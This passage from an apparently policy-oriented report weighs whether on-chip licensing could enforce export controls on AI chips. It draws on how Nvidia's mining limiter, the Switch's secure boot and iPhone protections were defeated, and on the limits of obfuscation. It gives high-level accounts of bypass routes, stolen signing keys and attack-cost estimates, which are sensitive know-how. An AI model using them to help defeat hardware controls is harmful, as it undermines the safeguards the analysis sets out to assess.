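The first failure was Nvidia's own mistake. In March 2021 it gave software developers and testers of pre-release Windows versions a driver, 470.05, that lacked the complete limiter. Two German hardware sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that an RTX 3060 with this driver could mine at full speed. Nineteen days after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*).

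Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already in circulation. The cards accepted it because its signature was genuine, and it had no expiry date, so people who had a copy could keep using it whatever Nvidia released later. The damage was somewhat limited because the driver worked only on Windows, while most large mining operations used Linux, and because some of the other checks still worked.

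This is the kind of flawed release that Petrie worried about in his licensing design, except that nobody had to search for the flaw. Nvidia's remedy also resembled his rollback counter. From mid-May 2021, new RTX 3060 cards would work only with driver 466.27 or later, which in Nvidia's numbering excluded 470.05. Smith guessed in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) that Nvidia had probably blown a fuse or two in the new chips so that they rejected older card firmware, and that the newer firmware then required a newer driver. The remedy protected only cards that had not yet left the factory, so those from the first eleven weeks or so could still use the faulty driver.

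Later that month Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that these would carry an LHR label because the same models had first been sold without a limit. The updated limiter lasted longer than the original, as this timeline shows.

| Date | Event | Share of full mining speed |
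|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limit | about 50% |
| By 16 March 2021 | Nvidia releases driver 470.05 by mistake | 100% in some set-ups |
| May 2021 | Nvidia ships cards with an updated limit | about 50% |
| August 2021 | The mining company NiceHash finds a partial way round it | 70% |
| November 2021 | NBMiner, a rival program, does slightly better | 72% |
| 7–8 May 2022 | NiceHash and NBMiner announce full unlocks for most cards | 100% |
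| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash announces a partial unlock of the third version | 90% |

The August and May figures for most cards come from TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022), and the November figure comes from tests by the mining pool 2Miners. A card running at 70% had recovered two-fifths of the speed the limiter removed.

NBMiner's partial unlock had also reached 70% of the full hash rate. KitGuru noted that users told the program what share of the full rate to aim for, rather than switching the limiter off. This suggests that the limiter reacted once it detected mining, and that NBMiner kept its activity just below the level that triggered it.

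With the full unlock, an RTX 3080 reached almost 100 MH/s, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, about the same as the 98 MH/s Smith and Cutress had listed for an unrestricted card. NiceHash did not reveal its method, presumably to keep Nvidia from fixing the flaw. It first released the unlock for Windows, and NBMiner released a Linux version almost immediately afterward. The unlock did not work on only two models, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a newer version of the limiter. Less than two weeks later, NiceHash recovered 90% of their speed. That release needed a recent Nvidia driver, so Nvidia could not have stopped it by requiring owners to replace old drivers.

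The updated limiter had therefore kept cards at half speed for about three months and most of them below full speed for just under a year. This probably helped somewhat while the shortage was at its worst, but it is unclear how many more cards reached gamers. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* reported that prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, before the full unlock appeared. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. TechPowerUp later reported that Nvidia had quietly dropped the limiter in driver 522.25, after an owner measured twice the usual hash rate on a restricted card.

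Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around $5 a day in March 2021. If half the speed meant half the profit, the limit cost the owner of 1,000 such cards about $2,500 a day, or $900,000 a year. Owners could remove the limit by downloading a mining program. In the cost formula C(n) = F + c·n, the developers of these programs bore the fixed cost F once, and the cost per card, c, was close to zero for everyone else. LHR is therefore a clear example of a limit defeated by a scalable attack.

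### The break-in at Nvidia

In February 2022, when miners had recovered some of the speed but not yet all of it, criminals broke into Nvidia's network. Nvidia said it learned of the breach on 23 February. It acknowledged that the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and was leaking it online (statement quoted in Fox Business, *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*). It had found no evidence of ransomware. Nvidia did not say how much data it had lost, and Cybersecurity Dive (2022) noted that it did not name the attacker.

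A group known as Lapsus$ claimed the attack. It said it held one terabyte of Nvidia's data, and it posted password hashes that it said belonged to employees, according to Vumetric's *NVIDIA confirms data was stolen in recent cyberattack* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* says the claimed data included hardware schematics, firmware and drivers. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* puts the amount the group published at 20 gigabytes, about 2% of the claimed total. Peter_Brosdahl's *Malware Released Using NVIDIA's Stolen Code Signing Certificates*, a news item on a hardware forum, says the leak included the source code of DLSS, Nvidia's software for sharpening game images. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied these details in its statement.

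The group threatened to publish more unless Nvidia removed LHR from its cards, according to Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022). It also gave the company until 4 March to make its graphics drivers open source. These demands show that a restriction on customers' hardware can make its manufacturer a target for extortion. They do not prove that the limiter was the reason for the break-in, since the group made them afterwards and had mixed motives.

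Lapsus$ was not a well-resourced attacker in RAND's sense. The group had eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers, based mainly in Britain and Brazil, according to the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts. The Board received no evidence of links to a state and found that the group did not use novel zero-day techniques. Groups of this type bought stolen passwords, tricked employees and hijacked phone numbers to intercept login codes. The Board did not try to attribute individual attacks conclusively, so its account of these methods does not establish how the intruders entered Nvidia.

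The group's size matches RAND's OC3 category, which allows ten people. The Board asked how companies could expect to hold off a state if their well-funded defences failed against a loose group that included juveniles. The same question applies to any plan that relies on a chip maker keeping its code secret. But the Board also found that some companies had resisted such attacks, particularly those that used stronger login checks and quickly noticed suspicious account activity.

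### Source code and signing keys

The leak also contained two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates. Such a certificate ties a public key to a company's name, and anyone with the matching secret key can sign programs in that name. Within days, security researchers found malicious programs with new Nvidia signatures, so the secret keys must have leaked too.

Both certificates had expired. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022) lists one as valid from September 2011 to September 2014 and the other from July 2015 to July 2018, and warns that criminals might use them to make malicious code look like Nvidia's. Windows could still accept drivers signed with them because Microsoft had made an exception for old hardware. Starting with Windows 10 version 1607, Microsoft required companies to submit new kernel drivers to it for signing. But it exempted drivers signed with a certificate issued before 29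 July 2015, as Cisco Talos' *old certificate new signature* explains.

Both certificates seem to have qualified for the exception, as ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* reports. The rule depends on the date of issue, and Nvidia's notice dates the newer certificate to 27 July 2015, two days before the cut-off. Vumetric's summary treats only the older certificate as covered, because the newer one expired after the cut-off.

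Stolen source code probably helps an attacker find a usable flaw sooner, but unlike a stolen signing key, it does not let him get a modified version past a working signature check. Even if Nvidia had published its drivers' source code as Lapsus$ demanded, miners could not simply have deleted the limiter and loaded the result, provided the handshake worked as Nvidia described.

An attacker with a signing key that devices still trust does not need a flaw, because the check accepts anything signed with that key. The two stolen certificates let the thieves sign software that some Windows computers would accept, but not firmware for Nvidia's cards, which check it against a separate key. Nvidia's notice covers only the Windows certificates. If the thieves had taken the firmware key, they could have signed a version without the limiter for every card that trusted that key.

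After a theft, the manufacturer can search leaked source code for flaws and fix them before an attacker uses them, although it can't make the code secret again. It has to revoke a stolen key, which means telling every device to stop trusting that key. ThreatDown thought Microsoft might be reluctant to revoke the Nvidia certificates, because this could also block genuine Nvidia drivers signed with the same keys.

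Revocation would be harder still for AI chips, because the owner of a restricted chip would benefit from the forged signature, whereas the owner of a Windows computer wants the update that blocks signed malware. An expiry date on the key would not help much either, because a chip that never connects to a network has no independent source for the date. The Windows case also shows that a manufacturer has to keep guarding retired keys for as long as any device accepts them.

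It is unclear whether the theft contributed to the full unlock about ten weeks later, because NiceHash has not disclosed its final method. NiceHash had already reached 70% six months before the break-in, without any known use of stolen code. Two developers announced full unlocks within about a day of each other, which might mean that they had learned of the same flaw or, equally, that one had studied the other's release.

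### How far the comparison carries over to AI chips

Petrie expected an on/off licence to be easier to build than LHR because LHR had to recognise mining. A reader commenting on Smith and Cutress's article pointed out that Intel had stopped people from running some of its processors faster than their rated speed, and that nobody had found a way round it. Billy Tallis of AnandTech replied that hardware can easily measure a clock speed, but that working out a program's purpose is an entirely different problem. He compared Nvidia's task to writing an antivirus engine.

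Petrie's licence, which only counts clock cycles, is much closer to Intel's case. An owner could not evade it by adjusting the workload to avoid detection, as miners apparently did with Nvidia's limiter in 2021. But this advantage disappears if a government wants to block only certain workloads, such as large training runs. The code would then have to detect training, and attackers could rewrite their programs to disguise it.

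The mistaken driver had nothing to do with recognising mining, so a similar mistake could also undermine a licensing scheme. If a manufacturer signed a test version of its licensing firmware with the licence check switched off, every chip with a low enough rollback counter would accept it. Without knowing the method behind the full unlock of May 2022, we cannot tell whether it would have worked against a simple licence.

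The limiter's opponents were weaker than those an export control would face, though not all of them were amateurs. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) describes NiceHash as one of the world's largest providers of mining software, and NiceHash had a business reason to put engineers on the problem. There is no sign that NiceHash or the developers of NBMiner had a state's budget or a chip laboratory. A commercial software developer needed only a year to get around the limiter, which is a bad sign for firmware that might have to hold for five and a half to eight years against a government.

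The miners also helped Nvidia by publishing their unlocks, because Nvidia learned on the same day as the public that its limiter had failed. A state that had unlocked its AI chips would keep that secret, and if it had stolen the source code, it would not post demands on a public channel.

One could object that Nvidia did not try very hard. It had already sold the cards, and when a miner unlocked one, Nvidia lost little more than some sales of mining cards and some goodwill among gamers. A company that could sell AI chips to a restricted country only while its licence check remained secure would have far more to lose, and could spend much more on testing and on guarding its keys. The chips would also be better protected, since the H100 has security hardware that Nvidia built for data centres.

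This is a good reason not to treat LHR's lifespan as a forecast. More money would probably buy better code and a longer delay before the first exploit. It would do less to prevent mistakes like driver 470.05, which Nvidia released within a month of assuring the press that users could not remove the limiter. A manufacturer can reduce that risk by keeping internal test versions away from the system that signs public releases, but it would have to do so without a lapse for as long as the chips remained worth unlocking.

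## The Nintendo Switch and the iPhone as locked devices in their owners' hands

Nintendo had more to lose than Nvidia if customers unlocked its hardware. It sold 63.5 million games for its Switch console in the year to March 2018, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2018), and a console that runs any program will also run copied games. Apple has similar reasons to control what runs on an iPhone, and it also has to protect the owner's data from thieves and spies. Both companies built their locks on secure boot, as the maker of a restricted AI chip would, and sold millions of devices to people who could take them apart at leisure.

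### The boot ROM flaw in the Switch

The Switch runs on the Tegra X1, an Nvidia processor whose boot ROM is supposed to start only genuine software. In April 2018, Katherine Temkin and the group ReSwitched disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM that let an attacker run any code "at the highest possible level of privilege", according to their report, quoted in Neowin's *Immutable Nvidia Tegra bootROM flaw opens door to Nintendo Switch exploits*.

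The official record, NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018), describes a buffer overflow in the boot ROM's recovery mode on some Tegra chips released before 2016. A buffer overflow happens when a program accepts more data than fits in the fixed amount of memory it has set aside. The surplus overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker who chooses that surplus carefully can take control of the program.

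The designers assumed that nobody without the signing key could decide what the chip runs. A signature check ensures this only if the code around it handles every input correctly, including malicious input. The boot ROM failed to do so, and because it was the first code to run, no earlier code could catch the mistake.

NVIDIA stressed in its security notice that an attacker needed physical access to the device's USB connection and could not exploit the flaw over the internet. It also said it knew of no malicious compromise of a Tegra device. This would reassure a customer worried about strangers, but it doesn't help a company defending against its own customers, who have physical access to the device.

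Keeping the code secret did not help much either. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes the boot ROM code as secret, yet researchers found the flaw in it. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Unpatchable hardware exploit leaves Nintendo facing security nightmare*, another group of console hackers, fail0verflow, said the bug was so obvious that several people had discovered it independently, and thought other teams would inevitably release an exploit. There is no sign that any of these groups had much money, so the fixed cost F of this attack was probably small.

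### Repairs that reached only new consoles

Nintendo had sold 17.79 million Switches by the end of March 2018, and no update could correct the boot ROM in any of them. The factory can write small corrections to the boot code, called iPatches, into the chip's fuses. But Neowin reported that the factory also sets a fuse that prevents later changes. PC Perspective's *Thou shalt not have unapproved fun on thy Nintendo Switch* (2018) quotes Ars Technica's conclusion that Nintendo could easily add the patches to new consoles but not to those it had already sold.

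Hackers had reportedly told Google, Nintendo and Nvidia about the flaw some three months before they published it. On 10 July 2018, about five and a half months after that private warning, a well-known Switch hacker, SciresM, passed on reports of new consoles that resisted the exploit, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* put the number of earlier consoles at nearly 20 million, so Nintendo had probably sold around 2 million more consoles with the flaw since the end of March.

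The first corrected consoles came with version 4.1.0 of the system software, which had a different weakness that Nintendo could fix with an update. So SciresM advised people who wanted a hackable console not to update, and added that the lower the version, the better. Petrie's licensing design would give owners of AI chips the same reason to leave their rollback counters low.

Cisco had also built the Tegra X1 into some of its products. To protect the ones already in use, Cisco (2018) released software that permanently disabled the recovery mode. The flaw remained in the boot ROM, but an attacker could no longer reach it. Someone who wanted to run their own programs on a Switch would have had no reason to install such a fix.

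A later flaw was easier to repair because it lay in the boot loader, a replaceable program that runs after the boot ROM. Its discoverer said that it defeated secure boot on every Tegra device released until then, except the Switch, which had a different boot loader. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit* reports that Nvidia had still not patched the flaw by 15 June, more than three months after the researcher told the company.

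MITRE warns that if a flaw cannot be patched, the owner may have to take the devices out of service and replace them. A manufacturer could replace the AI chips of a cloud company that rents them out, but a smuggler is unlikely to send his back. Nintendo still had some hold over its customers. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) mentions that Nintendo might detect hacked consoles and shut them out of online play, which many players would mind losing. An AI cluster in a hidden data centre, however, can run without any service from the manufacturer.

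Requiring physical access also protects AI chips less than it might seem to. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI chip had a similar flaw and that a technician earning $30 an hour needed ten minutes to unlock each chip. Labor would cost $5 per chip, so unlocking 100,000 chips would take $500,000 in wages and about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight people. Repeating the process after each of ten restarts would still cost only $50 per chip. An attack that requires physical access to every device can therefore still scale, provided that the same steps work on all of them.

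MITRE also describes a mistake that lets an attacker who opens one device compromise the others. Siemens put a separate security chip in its S7-1500 industrial controllers but loaded every controller with the same cryptographic material. Researchers showed that someone could use the chip from one controller to produce altered firmware that another would accept as valid. Giving each AI chip its own key, as Rohlf advises, avoids this failure, but it would not have protected the Switch, because its attackers did not need to know any key.

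### Firmware that comes with a proof

Nvidia has since changed how it writes some of its most sensitive firmware. It had usually used C, which allows memory errors like the one in the Switch. In the last quarter of 2018 it tried SPARK, a language with tools that can prove mathematically that a program is free of certain errors. *NVIDIA*, a case study by AdaCore, which supplies the tools, attributes the change to the general rise in attacks on firmware. It does not mention the Switch, although the trial began about half a year after the disclosure.

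A SPARK programmer writes conditions into the program. A precondition states what must be true when a routine starts, and a postcondition states what must be true when it ends. The tools then try to prove that the conditions and the language's own safety rules hold for every possible input. As a simple example, take a routine that copies n bytes of incoming data into a buffer of 256 bytes. The tools have to prove that

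0 ≤ n ≤ 256 for every n that can reach the routine.

If n comes from outside the device and nothing limits it, the proof fails and the programmer has to add a check. Without that check, tests with 10, 100 and 200 bytes would all have passed, but an attacker could trigger the bug with 257.

Nvidia's trial team took three months to convert nearly all of two programs from C to SPARK. One of the programs served as the root of trust for code on several other security processors. By the second quarter of 2022, the company had more than fifty developers trained in SPARK, up from five at the end of 2018. Its uses included integrity checks on the complete GPU firmware image and parts of boot ROMs. A manager in charge of secure boot, firmware updates and attestation had 20 engineers building components in SPARK. A licensing scheme would depend on these parts of a chip.

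The language has few drawbacks for the finished product. One engineer compared his new modules with equivalent ones in C and saw no difference in speed. A colleague had feared that development would take twice as long, but found the delay "a minor annoyance" when he kept to small, isolated pieces of code. Both are named Nvidia engineers, which gives their statements some weight, but AdaCore published the statements and naturally chose satisfied engineers.

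Two Nvidia engineers gave a public account in a talk at the DEF CON 33 security conference in 2025. Bristol, in *Proving Safety at Scale*, reports that each Nvidia chipset contains 10 to 40 small control processors of Nvidia's own design, and that the company had shipped more than a billion of these processors by 2024. The proofs cover selected modules of their firmware. Proven code can call C routines, and the tools prove that it calls them correctly, but engineers still have to test what the routines return.

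Most of the proofs also show only that a program has no run-time errors, such as overflows or access to memory outside its bounds. Fuller proofs show that a program does what its specification requires, and AdaCore says that Nvidia produces these only in some cases. The engineer who needed fuller proofs for an operating system called his first attempts to prove non-trivial algorithms "disastrous", though he later became an enthusiast.

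Even basic proofs are worth having. An Nvidia manager estimated that about 70% of common published vulnerabilities cannot occur in SPARK. If proofs removed 70% of the risk in the earlier example of ten firmware releases, the chance that at least one contained a usable flaw would fall from 65% to about 26%. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the manufacturer writes all the relevant code in SPARK and that flaws in licensing firmware resemble published vulnerabilities in general.

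Proving that firmware follows its specification does not fix errors in the specification. If a programmer used O'Gara and colleagues' loosely worded rule on licence IDs as the specification, the tools could prove that the firmware followed it, and an owner could still reuse his last licence. A proof also would not have prevented Nvidia's release of driver 470.05, because the developers had removed part of the limiter on purpose and the mistake was releasing the file to the public.

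The proof also assumes that the processor executes each instruction correctly, so it does not protect against glitching. It does not help if someone steals the signing key, either.

Hardware poses a less obvious difficulty. Nvidia's head of software security said his team was writing firmware for a custom chip and "had to" model the side effects of its registers for the proof. (A register is a small storage location, and software often controls a piece of hardware by writing to one.) The proof therefore holds for the hardware as the engineers described it, and does not cover an attacker who uses a register they left out. Attackers did something similar to the iPhone.

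### The iPhone as a success story

Proposals for on-chip limits have to answer the objection that owners have broken similar protections before. In January 2024 CNAS offered the iPhone's Secure Enclave as a counter-example. Later that year CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) called it "highly reliable" and contrasted it with the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency encryption device that had a built-in way for officials to read private data and turned out to have severe security weaknesses.

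Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes it as a separate subsystem inside the phone's main chip. It is meant to keep sensitive data safe even if an attacker takes over the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system. Several features support this:

- It has its own boot ROM and runs its own small operating system, so malicious software on the main processor does not share a processor with it.
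- It runs at lower clock speeds, which makes it harder to attack through the clock or the power supply.
- At each start its boot ROM generates a fresh random key to protect the memory it uses. Since the A11 chip of 2017, Apple has also protected that memory against replay, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of the contents.
- It passes keys to a dedicated encryption circuit over a private channel. According to Apple, the main processor can therefore read and write encrypted files without ever seeing the long-lived keys.

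An AI chip could use much of this design. Replay protection in particular would be useful for a chip's record of used licences.

But the enclave's good record is mostly in keeping secrets. CNAS also credits it with ensuring that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on the device, whereas Apple describes this as a function of secure boot, which begins in the boot ROM and lets only Apple's trusted operating system load. A licence check needs control over what runs at least as much as it needs secrecy, because its purpose is to stop the owner from running something. The relevant iPhone attack is therefore the jailbreak, in which owners remove Apple's restrictions from their own phones, and the iPhone's record against jailbreaks is worse.

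In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published an exploit for a flaw in the main boot ROM of iPhones from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). As with the Switch, the flaw was in code that handles the USB connection, an attacker needed physical access to the device, and no update could repair those already sold. Newer iPhones did not have the flaw.

The Secure Enclave still protected the data on most of those phones. A thief could use the exploit to start his own software, but he could not decrypt the owner's files without the passcode. The owner knew the passcode, so the exploit opened the phone to him and the enclave's protection made little difference.

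The exploit was published almost eight years after the first affected iPhone went on sale. A limit on AI chips that lasted as long would cover the five and a half to eight years that firmware might have to serve as a stopgap. But nobody knows whether others had found the flaw earlier and kept it secret.

### Operation Triangulation

In June 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky revealed that someone had been infecting its employees' iPhones with spyware. It called the campaign Operation Triangulation and found traces dating back to 2019. The attack arrived as an iMessage attachment and worked without any action by the victim. It combined four flaws that Apple had not known about. Kaspersky did not say who was behind it.

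One step of the attack puzzled the investigators for months. The attackers already had a good deal of control over the kernel, but the phone's hardware still protected some of the kernel's memory from them. They bypassed this protection by writing to hardware registers that were not publicly documented and that Apple's own firmware did not use. Kaspersky guessed that engineers had included the feature for debugging or testing, or had left it in by mistake, but could not work out how the attackers had learned of it.

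Apple's protection failed here because it assumed that nobody would use a feature unknown outside the company. Secrecy did not stop the attackers, and it made the attack harder to investigate. Apple fixed the flaw with a software update in July 2023. It could do so because its software could still block access to the registers and because the victims wanted the update.

Large processors contain many features for testing and debugging, such as the H100's operation counters. If an undocumented register could reset such a counter, the owner could lower the recorded usage even if the manufacturer had verified every line of its licensing code. The manufacturer can search for such features more easily than an outsider can because it has the design files, but the 2022 theft from Nvidia's network showed that it cannot count on being the only one who has them.

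Triangulation also complicates Rohlf's comparison between defeating export controls and jailbreaking a phone, because jailbreakers are not the iPhone's only attackers. Whoever built Triangulation used four previously unknown flaws and ran the campaign for years, which looks much more like the work of an intelligence service than of a hobbyist. But such attackers want to read other people's messages remotely. They don't need to permanently remove Apple's control over thousands of their own phones, so the iPhone's record against them is only partly relevant to an attacker who owns the chips.

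### What an iPhone exploit costs

Apple's payments to security researchers give a rough idea of how much a strong defender can make an attacker spend. Its bug bounty programme pays people who report flaws privately, and in October 2025 Apple doubled the top award to $2 million. To earn it, a researcher must demonstrate a complete chain of flaws that achieves what commercial spyware does, with no action by the victim. Bonuses, such as for also defeating the phone's optional Lockdown Mode, can take the total above $5 million. The maximum for getting into a locked phone with physical access was $500,000.

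A month earlier, Apple had introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The processor gives each block of memory a secret tag and blocks access by any program that uses the wrong tag. A program that overflows one block into the next will usually crash before an attacker can benefit. Apple said the work had taken five years. SPARK removes memory errors from a module before it ships, while tagging makes the remaining errors harder to exploit, so a chip maker could use both. However, tagging needs new hardware, so it cannot protect chips already in a customer's data centre.

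A bounty of a few million dollars is a better starting point for estimating the cost of an attack than an invented number, but it is not the same as that cost. A researcher can often sell the exploit to a spyware company instead, perhaps for more, and the price of a finished exploit does not show how many failed attempts came before it.

The next table uses the earlier cost formula, C(n) = F + c·n, and the same assumed price of $30,000 per AI chip. It omits c because running a finished exploit costs little. In the first two rows, F comes from Apple's bounty. In the other two, F is ten and a hundred times the larger bounty figure, to allow for a much better defence.

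| Development cost F | Added cost per chip, 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2,000 (7%) | $200 (0.7%) | $20 (0.07%) |
| $5 million | $5,000 (17%) | $500 (1.7%) | $50 (0.17%) |
| $50 million | $50,000 (167%) | $5,000 (17%) | $500 (1.7%) |
| $500 million | $500,000 (1,667%) | $50,000 (167%) | $5,000 (17%) |

If AI chip firmware were exactly as hard to break as an iPhone, the $5 million attack would add less than 0.2% to the $3 billion cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips. A defence 100 times as expensive to break would add only a sixth. To double the cost of the cluster, the cost of the attack, F, would have to reach $3 billion, 600 times the iPhone figure and three times the budget of the largest operations in RAND's scheme.

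This supports Rohlf's view that the iPhone's success cannot simply carry over to AI chips, but the difference lies in how concentrated ownership is, not in the total value of the locked devices. At about $300 each, the 17.79 million Switches that Nintendo had sold by March 2018 were worth some $5.3 billion, more than the value of 100,000 AI chips. But nobody owned more than a tiny share of them, and no player would have paid $5 million to unlock his own. A government that wants a cluster would get the whole benefit of unlocking the chips and could pay the full cost.

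It is less clear how much the extra money would buy. RAND's estimate for exploiting an unknown software flaw is in the same range whether the budget is $10 million or $1 billion. A government with the larger budget could attack several chips at once or pay for laboratory work, for which RAND's estimates do rise with the budget. To attack ordinary firmware, a state may need far less money than Rohlf expects it to spend.

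Other differences between the phone and the chip affect the price in both directions. An AI chip's firmware does not have to display photographs or open messages from strangers, so an attacker has fewer places to look for a mistake. Fewer outsiders know the firmware well, so an attacker might also have to train his own specialists. However, an attacker who owns the chip can crash it repeatedly in a laboratory, while a spy has to break into a phone without alerting its owner.

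The price of an iPhone exploit also depends on how long it lasts. Apple can send a fix to most iPhones as soon as it learns of a flaw, and owners generally install it, so anyone who wants to keep spying has to buy or develop another exploit. If each exploit cost $5 million and lasted six months, a spy would spend $50 million over five years. An owner who used a $5 million exploit to unlock 100,000 AI chips and then refused all updates would pay only once, which works out to $10 per chip per year over the same period.

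## What obfuscated code can and cannot hide

An attacker usually has to understand firmware before he can break it, so a manufacturer might hope to make exploits harder to develop by making its firmware very hard to understand. Companies already obfuscate software that runs on their customers' devices, such as streaming and payment apps, with mixed results. Theory explains some of the failures.

### How ordinary obfuscation works

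Machine code is hard to read even without obfuscation. Compilation removes the engineers' names and comments, so someone who extracts the firmware starts with a long list of elementary instructions. An obfuscator makes this list harder to follow. It can scramble the control flow, the order in which the program's steps run, by cutting the code into small pieces, shuffling them and adding branches that never run. It can also translate the sensitive part into instructions for an invented processor and include a small program, called a custom virtual machine, to interpret them. An analyst must then work out what the invented instructions mean before reading the code. Some obfuscators also encrypt the code and decrypt each part just before it runs.

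An obfuscated program still has to work. A processor can't execute encrypted instructions, so the decrypted ones have to appear somewhere in the machine. A custom virtual machine eventually has to compare the licence number with the last one used. Someone who controls the computer can pause the program, copy its memory and record what it reads and writes. They can often learn what they need from these records without deobfuscating the code.

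The firmware of an AI chip is harder to observe than a program on an ordinary computer because it runs on small processors inside the chip, where the owner can't simply use a debugger. If the chip also decrypts its firmware with a key held in its circuits, the owner sees only encrypted data until he extracts the key or finds a flaw that lets him read the chip's memory. This hardware protection is much stronger than obfuscation while it lasts. But if every chip of a model uses the same key, extracting it from one chip exposes the firmware of them all. The owner can then run the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the chip's processor, and observe it for as long as he likes.

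### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Too many people know how a cipher system works for it to stay secret, and replacing the whole system is much harder than replacing a key, which an army can do in minutes.

Secure boot and Petrie's licence check both follow this principle, since the chip never holds the keys used to sign firmware and licences. An owner who has read every line of the check still can't forge a licence, so the check contains no secret for obfuscation to protect. The chip must hold some secrets, most importantly its attestation key, but these are short numbers that dedicated hardware can guard.

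Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a manufacturer to publish its firmware. Keeping the firmware secret takes little effort and may delay an attacker. Relying on that secrecy is a mistake, because stealing the source code or extracting the firmware from one chip ends it for every chip at once. The protection Apple got from undocumented registers failed this way.

Obfuscation would also slow down people with legitimate reasons to inspect the firmware, including the outside auditors and independent researchers Petrie wanted to look for mistakes. A country that imports restricted chips would want to know that the licensing firmware can't do anything else, such as send data abroad. The manufacturer could show auditors the readable source code in private, but the auditors would also need a way to confirm that the obfuscated file came from that source.

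### Why no obfuscator can protect every program

Cryptographers once had more ambitious hopes for obfuscation. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who introduced public-key cryptography, suggested that a "one-way compiler" might create a public key by turning a readable encryption program into one too confusing to analyse.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, asked what such a compiler could achieve. Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a virtual black box. Its owner could give it inputs and see the outputs, but having the code would tell him nothing more. The formal definition compares two parties. The attacker A receives the obfuscated program O(P) and answers a yes-or-no question about P, such as whether a secret number inside it is odd. The simulator S never sees any code. It knows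 the size of P and can submit inputs to P and read the outputs. The obfuscator O meets the definition if for every efficient attacker there is an efficient simulator such that, for every program P,

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ ε.

Here S^P means that S can query P, an output of 1 means "yes", and ε is a number that shrinks extremely fast as the program grows. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size. Whatever the attacker can work out from the code, someone who can only query the program could work out almost as well.

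Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves this for all programs. They constructed programs that reveal their own secrets to anyone who holds them in any form. The main part of the argument is short:

1. Pick two random secret strings, a and b, each k bits long. Program L returns b if its input is a, and a string of zeros for any other input.
2. Program T takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b. Otherwise it returns 0. (T gives up after a set number of steps, so it always finishes.)
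3. An attacker with obfuscated copies of both programs gives L's code to T. Obfuscation hasn't changed what either program does, so T returns 1.
4. Now replace L with Z, a program that returns zeros for every input. The same attacker gets 0, except in the very unlikely case that b itself consists of zeros.
5. A simulator that can only submit inputs almost never notices the replacement. To do so, it would have to guess a, or write a program of its own that returns b when T runs it on a.

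With k = 128, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible strings. An attacker with the code needs only one run, while a simulator making a billion guesses a second for ten years would have less than one chance in 10^21 of finding the right string.

The proof then joins L and T into one program with a switch. The program behaves like L when the switch is at 0 and like T when it is at 1. Anyone who holds the program's code, however obfuscated, can set the switch to 1 and give the program its own L half as input. Someone who can only query the program as a black box can't do this, because they have no code to give it.

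The proof needs a further step for circuits because they accept only inputs of a fixed size, and obfuscation may make L's code too large for T's input. It therefore uses a version of T that can test programs larger than that input. The paper also proves a stronger result, in which the attacker recovers the complete original source code from any program that behaves identically. Even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time fails on these programs.

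The theorem proves that every obfuscator fails to protect some programs, not that every obfuscated program can be broken. Barak and colleagues call their own example "somewhat contrived". It relies on a routine that tests whether other programs contain its secrets, which licensing firmware has no reason to include. They wrote that their result does not rule out methods that make programs unintelligible in some other precise sense, and that such methods could still help protect software.

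The paper also proves that restricting obfuscation to very simple circuits doesn't make it possible in general, if widely believed assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers hold. It constructs signature schemes that meet the normal definition of security, but anyone who holds a program that signs with the secret key can recover that key. These schemes are contrived too, but they show that a secure signature scheme doesn't automatically stay secure when a manufacturer gives customers the signing program, however well obfuscated.

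Rohlf was therefore right that obfuscating firmware provides no security guarantee. The main reason is the lack of any proof that ordinary obfuscation will withstand attack, rather than the 2001 theorem, though there is no proof that it will fail either.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

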